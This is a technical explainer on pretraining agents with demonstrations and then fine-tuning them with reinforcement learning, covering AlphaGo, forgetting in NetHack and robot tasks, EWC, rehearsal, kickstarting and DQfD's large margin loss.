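# Pretraining on Demonstrations and Fine-Tuning on Reward: Does the Learned Behaviour Survive?

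## What is demonstration pretraining with reward fine-tuning, and what counts as survival?

Demonstration pretraining with reward fine-tuning trains an artificial agent in two stages. First, a neural network learns to copy demonstrations, which are recordings of the situations a human or another agent met and the actions they took. The same network then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it acts, receives rewards and adjusts to earn more of them. Engineers have trained Go programs, video-game players and chatbots this way.

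Reward fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, so some loss of the demonstrated behaviour is intended. The demonstrator made mistakes, and reward can correct them. But agents also lose skills they will need later, and this loss may not show up in the reward as it happens. How much survives depends on the training method and, more than one might expect, on the definition of survival.

### States, actions, policies and values

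Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop in which an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. In an Atari game, the state is the last few frames on the screen and the action is a joystick move. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in the same terms, with the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action.

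The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

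The usual way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. It adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions in the dataset $D$ as probable as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

For language models the same procedure goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning, and the recorded actions are example responses.

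Learning from reward comes in two main forms. A policy gradient method changes the policy directly, and Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo shows neatly how close this is to imitation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network with parameters $\sigma$ on human moves, then copied it into a second network with parameters $\rho$ and trained the copy on wins and losses. The two updates were

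$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

In the imitation update, $a$ is the move a human played. In the reward update, $a_t$ is a move the network played, and $z_t$ is $+1$ if the network won that game and $-1$ if it lost. The reward update therefore makes moves from games the network won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. It doesn't use the human games, so human habits last only as long as they help the network win or no update happens to disturb them, unless the designers add something to protect them.

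Conversely, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient. The reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the demonstrated response and zero for every other response. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model currently gives the demonstrated response, so the reward is larger when the model is less likely to produce it.

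The other form of reward learning goes through values. A Q-function, or critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The best possible Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

which says that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this into a loss by squaring the gap between the two sides:

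$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

An agent of this kind usually draws its training batches from a replay buffer, a store of past steps $(s, a, r, s')$, and acts by choosing the action with the highest value. It has no separate policy, so an error in the values leads directly to an error in behaviour.

One more quantity recurs throughout the subject. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

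$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when the policies $p$ and $q$ are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on which policy is $p$. Suppose a pretrained Go policy splits evenly between two openings, and after reward fine-tuning it plays one of them 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.51 with the pretrained policy as $p$, and 0.37 with the tuned policy as $p$. Many training methods penalize the agent for diverging from its pretrained policy by this measure.

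### Why people use both stages

Imitation alone rarely beats the demonstrator. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) trained networks only to copy a human player on 42 Atari games, and the networks scored worse than the human in every game. This is partly because errors compound. A small mistake takes the network into a state the demonstrator never visited, where the demonstrations don't show what to do, and the next mistake is likely to be larger. Imitation training also doesn't distinguish good recorded actions from bad ones.

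Training on reward alone has the opposite weakness. An agent that starts from random actions may never reach a first success, and then it has nothing to reinforce. In the Atari game Pitfall, penalties are everywhere and rewards are very rare. Hester and colleagues reported that their agent, DQfD, which learned from demonstrations and reward together, was the first to earn any positive reward on it. They also had a practical motive. Where no accurate simulator exists, an agent has to learn on the real system, where millions of steps of terrible performance are unacceptable.

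Demonstrations are not always necessary. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play without any human games. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), within its first 24 hours of training it beat a player trained on human games. Go suits this approach because one side wins every game of self-play, so even a beginner regularly has wins to learn from.

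### On-policy and off-policy learning

An on-policy method learns only from data that the current policy has just produced. An off-policy method can also learn from older data or from another agent's. (Offline learning is a different notion: it means training on a fixed dataset with no fresh interaction at all, while online learning keeps collecting.)

DQfD is off-policy. Its TD loss is computed from the reward that followed an action and the value of the best next action, so it can be applied to a human's moves as well as the agent's own. Hester and colleagues therefore kept the human demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently and continued to train on them throughout the second stage.

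Most reinforcement learning of language models, by contrast, is on-policy or close to it. The policy gradient is an average over the actions the current policy would take, but text from another source comes from a different distribution. Weighting each token by the ratio $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$, where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the text, can correct for this, but the correction becomes erratic as the two policies diverge.

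Training data is often only close to on-policy because writing long responses is slow, so engineers let some machines generate text while others update the model. A training batch can then mix responses from several earlier versions of the policy, as *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes. *DORA* (2026) sets a limit $K$ on how many versions old a response may be. This staleness can harm training. In the experiments of *GAC* (2026), the common policy gradient method GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt, was less accurate at a staleness of 16 than in an on-policy run, and its training collapsed at 32. Corrections can make older data usable. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusted both the weight of each token and the estimate of how much it had helped, and the method kept its advantage with data 64 steps old.

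Even so, a response from 64 updates ago comes from a recent version of the same model, whereas a DQfD demonstration comes from a human and stays in the buffer permanently. DQfD also learns a Q-function, which many language-model methods lack. A finding from one setting therefore needs to be tested in the other before it is assumed to hold there.

### Four senses of survival

Survival should usually be measured against the pretrained policy rather than the demonstrator, because fine-tuning cannot destroy behaviour that the policy never learned in pretraining. A pretrained policy may not match its demonstrator closely. AlphaGo's imitation network predicted 57.0% of expert moves in games it had not seen. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) started from a network that had cloned 115 billion steps of a rule-based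 bot playing the dungeon game NetHack. The bot routinely got past the first level, but the network rarely did.

The most common measure is the score, such as points, win rate or success rate, before and after fine-tuning. It is easy to measure and is what most users care about, but it is weak evidence of whether the demonstrated behaviour survived. In the Atari game Road Runner, for example, agents trained on reward typically get superhuman scores by exploiting the scoring in a way that looks nothing like human play. An agent can therefore score well even if little of the demonstrated behaviour remains.

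A more direct measure is the log-probability that the tuned policy gives to the demonstrator's actions, averaged over the recorded states. Wołczyk and colleagues measured this for a simulated robot that already knew how to push an object around a wall, using recordings of the pretrained policy in place of a demonstrator. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on a longer task, the robot still gave high probability to some of the right actions, but its success rate at pushing was already zero. Much later it learned to push again, but the probabilities never returned to their original level because it had found a different way to do the task. So a policy can succeed without returning to the original actions, or keep many of them and still fail because the task needs every step in the sequence.

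Both measures can miss a loss of skill in states the agent now rarely reaches. Zhao and colleagues distinguish, for language models, between whether a model reaches a useful state and whether it picks a useful action once there. If an agent no longer reaches a state, researchers can test what it would do there by starting it in that state. Wołczyk and colleagues started NetHack episodes at the points where the bot had first entered level 4 or the puzzle level called Sokoban, and averaged the results of 200 such episodes. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of connected rooms, they tested agents directly in Room 7, the first room their pretraining had covered. During fine-tuning, the agents started in the game's first room and did not reach Room 7 until about 20 million steps. Until then, the scores of agents with and without protection against forgetting were similar, but in the direct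 test the unprotected agent's success in Room 7 was already falling.

The last sense of survival is variety of behaviour. Human experts often disagree about the best action, and a cloned policy reproduces some of that spread. Reward fine-tuning tends to concentrate the policy on whatever works best. A standard measure of variety is entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is 0.69 for the even split between two openings in the earlier example and 0.33 for the 90–10 split. If the two openings are equally good, this shift does not change the score. For whole solutions, one can sample many attempts and count how many really differ. The lost variety may matter later, since a policy gradient can reinforce only actions that the policy still tries. Researchers therefore also ask about coverage, which is whether the policy keeps some probability on every action the demonstrator might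 take.

### AlphaGo's two policies

AlphaGo is the classic case in which these measures give different results. Silver and colleagues trained the imitation policy on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online Go server. They then fine-tuned a copy of it on reward for one day, using 10,000 batches of 128 games, each against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself. The second stage succeeded as measured by score. The reward-trained policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

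The finished program did not play straight from either policy, however. It searched ahead, and at each position it explored the move with the highest sum of two quantities: the move's average value so far, and a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $P$ is the probability a policy network assigns to it. A move with almost no probability gets almost no bonus, so the search rarely tries it.

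For $P$, AlphaGo's search worked better with the weaker imitation policy than with the stronger reward-trained one. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because humans pick "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. That fits the way the search uses $P$, but it remains a presumption. A second network, which estimated who would win from a given position, did better in the search when it learned from the reward-trained policy's games than when it learned from the imitation policy's. The human spread of moves survived in the final program because its designers kept the imitation network as it was before reward training and used it to propose moves.

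### Unlearning and forgetting

All these measures change over time, and a low reading early in fine-tuning doesn't show whether the agent can recover. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, call a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning "unlearning" if the agent may still recover from it. They use "forgetting" only for damage to the pretrained network so severe that recovery becomes nearly impossible.

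Zhou and colleagues' example is a simulated kitchen robot. They pretrained it on recorded data with three offline reinforcement learning algorithms, CQL, IQL and Cal-QL, then discarded the data and let it continue learning from its own experience. Performance dropped under all three. With CQL and IQL it went to nearly zero and stayed low, which is forgetting. With Cal-QL it recovered, though the robot struggled to improve beyond its pretrained level. Zhou and colleagues think some unlearning may be unavoidable, because in a task with rare rewards a slight change of action can turn success into failure.

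Testing the agent at one point in training cannot distinguish the two cases, so one has to keep training and test again. It also helps to train another agent from scratch on the same task. If the pretrained agent learns no faster than that one, the pretraining was wasted, whatever the final score. Wołczyk and colleagues found this with their robot on the full sequence of four tasks, where ordinary fine-tuning was virtually indistinguishable from training from scratch. Any claim of recovery also needs a stated measure. The robot's success rate at pushing an object around a wall recovered, but the probability of its original actions never did.

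## Why do agents forget skills they have stopped using?

A neural network holds all of an agent's skills in one set of weights. Reward fine-tuning adjusts those weights using only the states the agent currently visits, but each adjustment also changes what the agent would do in other states. If the agent has stopped visiting the states where it uses a skill, it gets no reward there to correct these changes, and the skill may be gone by the time the agent needs it again.

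Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task's states into two groups, CLOSE and FAR. The agent can easily reach CLOSE states from the start, but it must pass through them to reach FAR states. In a video game, CLOSE might be the first level and FAR the later ones. An agent can begin fine-tuning with good skills for FAR and lose them while it practises on CLOSE. A faulty critic can also destroy skills, but this kind of forgetting can happen even when every update is right for the state that produced it.

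### Interference

The side effect of one state's updates on another state's behaviour is called interference, and a short formula approximates it. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the action turns out better than expected by an amount $A$, known as its advantage. A policy gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the log-probability of some action $a'$ in another state $s'$ by about

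$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s') \approx \eta\, A \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')$$

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) derive this for language models in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, with problems and solutions in place of states and actions. If the two probabilities depend on different weights, the dot product is zero, and making $a$ more likely doesn't change the probability of $a'$ in $s'$. If the dot product is negative, $a'$ becomes less likely.

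Wołczyk and colleagues built a toy task, AppleRetrieval, with a network small enough to follow by hand. The agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it home. It observes $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and moves right with probability $\sigma(w \cdot o + b)$, where $o$ is the observation, $w$ and $b$ are the network's only weights, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The agent first learned the return trip alone, then trained on the whole task.

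An update that favours "right" on the way out raises $b$ and lowers $w$. When it raises $w \cdot o + b$ by $1 + c^2$ units on the way out, it also raises it by $1 - c^2$ units on the way back. With $c = 0.5$ these are 1.25 and 0.75 units, so most of the increase carries over to the return trip, where "right" is the wrong action. With $c = 1$ none of it carries over. In the experiments, forgetting was worse for small $c$. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent then rarely reached the return trip early in training.

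### The state coverage gap

Wołczyk and colleagues name two common situations in which interference wipes out pretrained skills. One is a state coverage gap, where the pretrained policy performs well mostly on FAR and poorly on CLOSE. An example is a robot that can already pick up and place objects but now has to open a drawer first.

A task with only two states shows what can go wrong. The agent starts in $s_0$. With probability $\theta$ it moves to $s_1$ and earns 1; otherwise it stays and earns $r_0$. In $s_1$ it stays with probability $f(\theta)$ and earns 1, or falls back to $s_0$ and earns $r_1$. A single weight, $\theta$, therefore controls behaviour in both states. With a discount of 0.9, the value of starting in $s_0$ is

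$$v_0(\theta) = 10 \cdot \frac{\theta + r_0(1-\theta)(1 - 0.9f) + 0.9\,\theta\, r_1 (1-f)}{1 - 0.9f + 0.9\,\theta}$$

In the state coverage gap example, $r_0 = 0$, $r_1 = -1$ and $f(\theta) = 2|\theta - 0.5|$. Pretraining took place only in $s_1$ and left $\theta$ at 0, where $f = 1$. The agent therefore always stays in $s_1$, as it should, but it also never leaves $s_0$, so its value from the start is 0. The best policy is $\theta = 1$, which moves to $s_1$ at once, stays there and collects 10.

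Fine-tuning begins by raising $\theta$, because leaving $s_0$ increases the reward. Each increase in $\theta$ also lowers $f$, so the agent starts to leave $s_1$ too. The gain and the loss balance at $\theta = 0.11$. The value there is 2.22, the agent leaves $s_1$ on 22% of its steps in that state, and any small change to $\theta$ lowers the value. To reach the best policy, the agent would have to pass through $\theta = 0.5$, where the value is only 0.34. Gradient steps don't cross this low-value region, so an agent that began with a perfect skill in $s_1$ ends up with less than a quarter of the possible reward.

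### The imperfect cloning gap

An imperfect cloning gap arises when the pretrained policy is a slightly faulty copy of one that does well on the whole task. Small errors near the start of an episode do the most harm because they determine which states the agent sees. Suppose a game's first level takes 300 steps and an expert makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of them. The expert finishes the level 74% of the time, but a copy that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps finishes it 5% of the time. The copy may be quite good at level 2, but it rarely reaches it, so nearly all of its updates come from level 1.

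Something similar happens in the two-state task with $r_0 = 0.99$, $r_1 = 0$ and a different $f$ that always lies between 0.95 and 1. The best policy is again $\theta = 1$, with a value of 10. A cloning error of 0.05 puts $\theta$ at 0.95, and from there the value rises as $\theta$ falls. Fine-tuning therefore lowers $\theta$ to 0.08, where the value is 9.93, almost the maximum. But in $s_0$, the agent now moves to $s_1$ on only 8% of its steps, whereas the expert did so every time.

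### Four remedies

Researchers in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, had developed methods to reduce forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues added four of these methods to ordinary fine-tuning. In the formulas below, $\pi_*$ is the pretrained policy and $\theta_*$ denotes its weights.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) charges the agent for changing weights that mattered in pretraining:

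$$L_{\mathrm{EWC}} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{*,i})^2$$

Here $F_i$, taken from the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the pretrained policy's action probabilities depend on weight $i$. During fine-tuning, EWC uses the old weights and the values of $F$, so it needs no old data.

Rehearsal by behavioural cloning keeps a store $B$ of states from pretraining and charges the agent for acting differently in them:

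$$L_{\mathrm{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\right]$$

Kickstarting, one of a wider family of KL penalties, makes the same comparison in the states that the current policy visits:

$$L_{\mathrm{KS}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\right]$$

Episodic memory keeps old examples in the replay buffer permanently, much as DQfD keeps its human demonstrations, and the agent continues to learn from them with its usual loss. It therefore suits only off-policy methods.

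### NetHack

NetHack has an imperfect cloning gap. The policy cloned from the bot rarely got past the first dungeon level. It had 33 million parameters and averaged 5,218 points playing a human monk, the only character in the study. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned it with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, and rewarded it for increasing the game score.

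Ordinary fine-tuning degraded the policy so much that it ended with an average of 647 points, fewer than the 776 of an agent trained from scratch. The average was 3,976 with EWC, 7,610 with rehearsal and 10,588 with kickstarting, which was a record for neural networks at the time. Score is an imperfect measure of progress in NetHack, since expert players can finish the game with a low one, but the kickstarted agent also explored more, collected more gold and reached deeper levels (2.66 on average, against 1.02 after ordinary fine-tuning).

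Kickstarting suits this case because the cloned policy already acts roughly as it should on the first level, so staying close to it there does the agent little harm. Once the agent gets deeper, the penalty applies to the deeper states too. The comparison with rehearsal isn't entirely clean, however, because the kickstarting penalty faded during training, halving about every 35,000 updates, while the rehearsal penalty stayed constant.

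A Minecraft agent had shown a similar pattern two years earlier. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), the agent first learned to imitate human players and was then rewarded for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. With a kickstarting penalty, it made the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes and the agent obtained only early items such as logs, planks and crafting tables. The developers attributed this to the agent losing the later skills while it was still practising the first ones.

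In tests that began at NetHack's Sokoban levels, where the player pushes boxes to solve a puzzle, the kickstarted agent struggled to keep its skill. Solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward, but it unlocks equipment that matters later. Kickstarting's penalty applies only in states from the agent's own games, and early in fine-tuning the agent never reached Sokoban in those games. Rehearsal used stored games played by the bot, which include the puzzle and its solution, so the agent kept practising.

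However, preserving the skill wasn't enough for an agent to use it. In full games from the first level, only the kickstarted agent scored above zero on Sokoban, and its score was just 0.04. The rehearsing agent reached only level 1.7 on average, so it probably almost never got to the puzzle it could still solve. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the robot

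The other two experiments have state coverage gaps. In Montezuma's Revenge, pretraining covered only Room 7 and the rooms after it. With rehearsal on more than 500 recorded runs of the pretrained agent, the agent learned faster and reached a higher final score than with ordinary fine-tuning or training from scratch. Once the agents began to reach Room 7, the ordinarily fine-tuned agent improved there but never regained its pretrained success rate. Rehearsal and EWC kept that rate steady throughout. When Wołczyk and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other starting rooms, rehearsal reduced the loss of skill in two of them.

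Wołczyk and colleagues gave a simulated robot a task with four stages in each episode: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a peg out of a wall and pushing an object around a wall. They pretrained the robot on only the last two stages, after which it solved those two every time. They then trained it on the full sequence with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method. With rehearsal, the robot completed all four stages in 80% of episodes, which requires a success rate of about 95% per stage. Episodic memory was the second most successful method, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) was third.

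Without protection against forgetting, the robot's success on the two pretrained stages collapsed while it was still learning to hammer and push, then recovered slowly. By 500,000 steps, the probabilities of the pretrained policy's actions had fallen sharply along all the recorded push-wall trajectories.

Wołczyk and colleagues varied the number of new tasks before the two familiar ones to see how the length of the absence affects forgetting. They measured forward transfer, which compares an agent's success over the whole of training with that of an agent starting from scratch. A value of 0 means pretraining gave no advantage, and 1 means perfect success throughout. Each cell gives the value for the peg stage, then the push-wall stage.

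| New tasks before the familiar ones | Ordinary fine-tuning | EWC | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.94 / 0.97 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, even one new task removed most of the benefit, and four removed essentially all of it. Rehearsal preserved the benefit regardless of the number of new tasks. The standard rehearsal store held 10,000 examples, but 100 were enough for good performance after a larger initial drop.

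The most informative test reversed the order, putting the familiar tasks before the new ones. The robot forgot nothing, and ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the protected versions. The network and the skills were the same, but the robot now practised the old skills in every episode. This is strong evidence that forgetting came from the missing practice rather than from reward training itself.

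Kickstarting failed completely in both of these tasks. It also ties the agent to the pretrained policy in CLOSE states, where that policy is untrained and its actions are arbitrary. In the two-state task, the pretrained policy never leaves $s_0$, so the kickstarting penalty there is $-\log(1-\theta)$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches its best value of 1. Rehearsal avoids this problem because its stored states all come from FAR, so the agent is free to learn new behaviour on CLOSE.

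### When the pretrained policy is poor

All of these remedies preserve mistakes along with skills. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that these methods can do harm if the pretrained policy is poor, because they stop the agent from improving on it. It may also be hard to tell in which states the old behaviour is worth protecting.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple rule for this choice on 63 combinations of simulated task, dataset and pretraining method. The rule is to preserve the pretrained policy if it earns more reward than the recorded data did on average, and otherwise to keep training on the data. Methods that preserve the policy did better in 24 of the 32 cases where the policy was clearly better than the data, and methods that keep training on the data did better in 19 of the 23 cases where it was clearly worse.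 The rule is useful but rough, since an average score doesn't show which parts of a policy are good.

### Do large models forget in the same way?

Wołczyk and colleagues recommended routinely protecting against forgetting during reward fine-tuning. But they had not tested models with more than a billion parameters or methods that train only a small part of a model. Later work on robots has tested both, and its results partly contradict their recommendation.

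In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on one task after another, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. With no other protection against forgetting, success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points on average. Adding EWC made the results worse. On one set of tasks, average success at the end was 66.1% with EWC and 81.2% without it, because the EWC penalty interfered with learning new tasks.

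Forgetting returned when Hu and colleagues removed either the large model or LoRA. They measured success on held-out tasks, which the pretrained model could partly do but did not practise during fine-tuning. With a 12-million-parameter network in place of the 7-billion-parameter model, success fell from about 56% to zero. With the large model but without LoRA, so that every weight could change, it fell from about 52% to zero. They also estimated how strongly updates for a new task would disturb pretrained skills, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. A large network seems to have enough room for most updates to leave the old skills undisturbed.

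The two studies agree about small networks in which every weight can change, the kind Wołczyk and colleagues used. Their advice to routinely protect skills doesn't carry over to large models trained with LoRA, at least on these benchmarks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) likewise finds much less forgetting in large pretrained models than in small policies trained from scratch.

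*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) questions the benchmarks because their tasks often appear in the models' pretraining data, so a high score may reflect skills the model had already memorised. On real-world demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning on one task after another caused severe forgetting. This is consistent with another result from Hu and colleagues, in which forgetting rose from 0.3 to 78.7 percentage points when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The real-world result leaves open how well reinforcement learning with LoRA would preserve skills on real robots.

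Even where a large model forgets little, guidance from a supervised policy can speed up learning. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, trained the robot model OpenVLA with PPO and LoRA. After a million steps, kickstarting towards a supervised policy gave 77% success in unfamiliar conditions, and cloning stored demonstrations gave 74%. Ordinary PPO that started from the supervised policy reached 69%. The methods ranked in the same order as in NetHack, and here too the supervised policy could already do the start of the task. But the differences are small, each setting had only one or two training runs, and the two guided versions started from a less trained model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about guidance than about forgetting.

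Interference also affects language models, even though engineers choose the prompts and can keep every problem in the training set. A model may still stop producing a correct solution to one of those problems. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and tracked correct solutions that the original model had written. As training went on, the updates increasingly lowered the probability of those solutions. *POPE* (2026) describes a related effect in which training on an easy problem stalls progress on an unrelated hard one. In all five domains tested in *Agentic-OPD* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to use tools over many turns lost the ability to solve some tasks that its earlier versions had solved.

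## How does a large margin loss build demonstrated actions into a value function?

DQfD picks actions by Q-value, so it keeps a demonstrated action only as long as that action has the highest value in its state. It therefore applies a supervised loss, called the large margin loss, to the Q-function. This loss raises the value of the demonstrated action and lowers the value of the highest-valued alternative until the demonstrated action's value is higher by a set margin.

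### The missing values

A demonstration records what followed from one action in each state. DQfD's Atari agents chose among 18 actions, so a typical recorded state has no evidence about the other 17. The network's value estimates for those actions depend on its random initial weights and on how it generalizes from other states.

TD learning spreads these errors because its target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ uses the highest value in the next state, whether or not any data support it. Suppose the demonstrated action there is worth 5, but the network gives an untried action a value of 8. With a discount of 0.99, the target for the previous state is too high by 2.97, and ten steps back the error is still 2.7. An agent playing the game could try the overrated action, earn less than expected and correct the value, but an agent pretraining on recordings cannot. Hester and colleagues give this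 as the reason pretraining has no useful effect without a supervised loss.

Good demonstrations cause a further problem because they mostly visit good states, so training raises the values there. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* that, from such data, Q-learning cannot distinguish a good recorded action from a state where any action would have done well. In their experiments, Q-learning failed completely when trained only on demonstrations.

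### The loss and its gradient

For a state $s$ in which the demonstrator took action $a_E$, the large margin loss is

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $l(a_E,a)$ is 0 for the demonstrated action and a positive margin $m$ for every other action. DQfD used $m = 0.8$. The maximum runs over all actions, including $a_E$ itself, so the loss can't be negative. An equivalent form makes the hinge visible:

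$$J_E(Q) = \max\left(0,\; m + \max_{a \neq a_E} Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_E)\right)$$

With a margin of 0.8, if the demonstrated action has a value of 5 and the best other action has a value of 6, the loss is 1.8. If the other action has a value of 4.5, the loss is 0.3, because the demonstrated action leads by less than the margin. If the other action has a value of 4, the loss is zero.

Let $a^*$ be the action that attains the maximum in the first formula. The slope of the loss with respect to each value is then

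$$\frac{\partial J_E}{\partial Q(s,a)} = \mathbf{1}[a = a^*] - \mathbf{1}[a = a_E]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent lowers $Q(s,a^*)$ and raises $Q(s,a_E)$ with equal force, and the force is the same whether the demonstrated action is behind by 5 or ahead by 0.5. Once it leads by more than the margin, $a^*$ is $a_E$, the two terms cancel and the loss has no effect. At a lead of exactly $m$ the loss has a kink, where any mixture of the two slopes is valid. Mathematicians therefore speak of a subgradient.

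The margin has to be positive because, with $m = 0$, a Q-function that gave every action the same value would have zero loss without preferring the demonstrated action.

Each update lowers the value of only the strongest competing action. This can be slow when there are thousands of actions, so a variant called strict DQfD instead averages the loss over every action that violates the margin. According to *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023), the strict version did considerably better than the original on many block-building tasks with rare rewards.

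The loss also corrects the TD targets. When the demonstrated action has the highest value in the next state, the maximum selects it, and the target becomes $r + \gamma Q(s', a'_E)$, the value of continuing as the demonstrator did. The values of untried actions then don't affect the target. They still don't estimate the return from those actions, because the loss has only pushed them below the value of the demonstrated one.

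### DQfD's objective and algorithm

DQfD minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$J = J_1 + \lambda_{10} J_{10} + \lambda_E J_E + \lambda_w J_w$$

$J_1$ is the one-step TD loss, computed with double Q-learning. The current network selects the best next action, and an older copy of it, the target network, estimates that action's value. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum over noisy values.

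$J_{10}$ is a TD loss over ten steps. It pulls $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{9} r_{t+9} + \gamma^{10} \max_a Q(s_{t+10},a)$$

so a single update can carry a reward back ten steps, which helps when the dataset is small and rewards are rare. $J_w$, known as L2 regularisation, penalises large network weights, to discourage the network from memorising a dataset of between 5,574 and 75,472 steps per game. Hester and colleagues set $\lambda_{10}$ and $\lambda_E$ to 1 and $\lambda_w$ to 0.00001.

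The margin loss cannot replace the TD losses, because it compares actions only within a state. Adding 100 to every action's value in one state leaves $J_E$ unchanged but violates the Bellman equation. A network trained on $J_E$ alone could copy the demonstrator well and still have values that the first TD updates would overturn. Pretraining with both kinds of loss gives the agent a Q-function that ranks the demonstrated actions highest and is roughly consistent from one state to the next.

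The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Put the demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently, and start with a randomly initialised network.
2. Pretrain for 750,000 updates on batches of demonstrations, using all four losses. The agent does not play during this stage.
3. Begin reward fine-tuning. In each state, take the action with the highest value, except that 1% of the time the agent picks an action at random.
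4. Store each new step in the buffer. When the buffer is full, overwrite the agent's oldest steps but never the demonstrations.
5. Draw a batch that mixes demonstrations with the agent's own steps. Apply the TD losses and the weight penalty to everything in it, and the margin loss only to the demonstrations.
6. Update the network, copy it to the target network at regular intervals, and return to step 3.

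The margin loss thus stays active at full weight throughout reward fine-tuning. It never applies to the agent's own steps, which have no demonstrated action. Treating the agent's choices as demonstrations would reinforce every random move and mistake. The loss can still influence behaviour in states that only the agent has visited, because the same network weights produce the values for every state.

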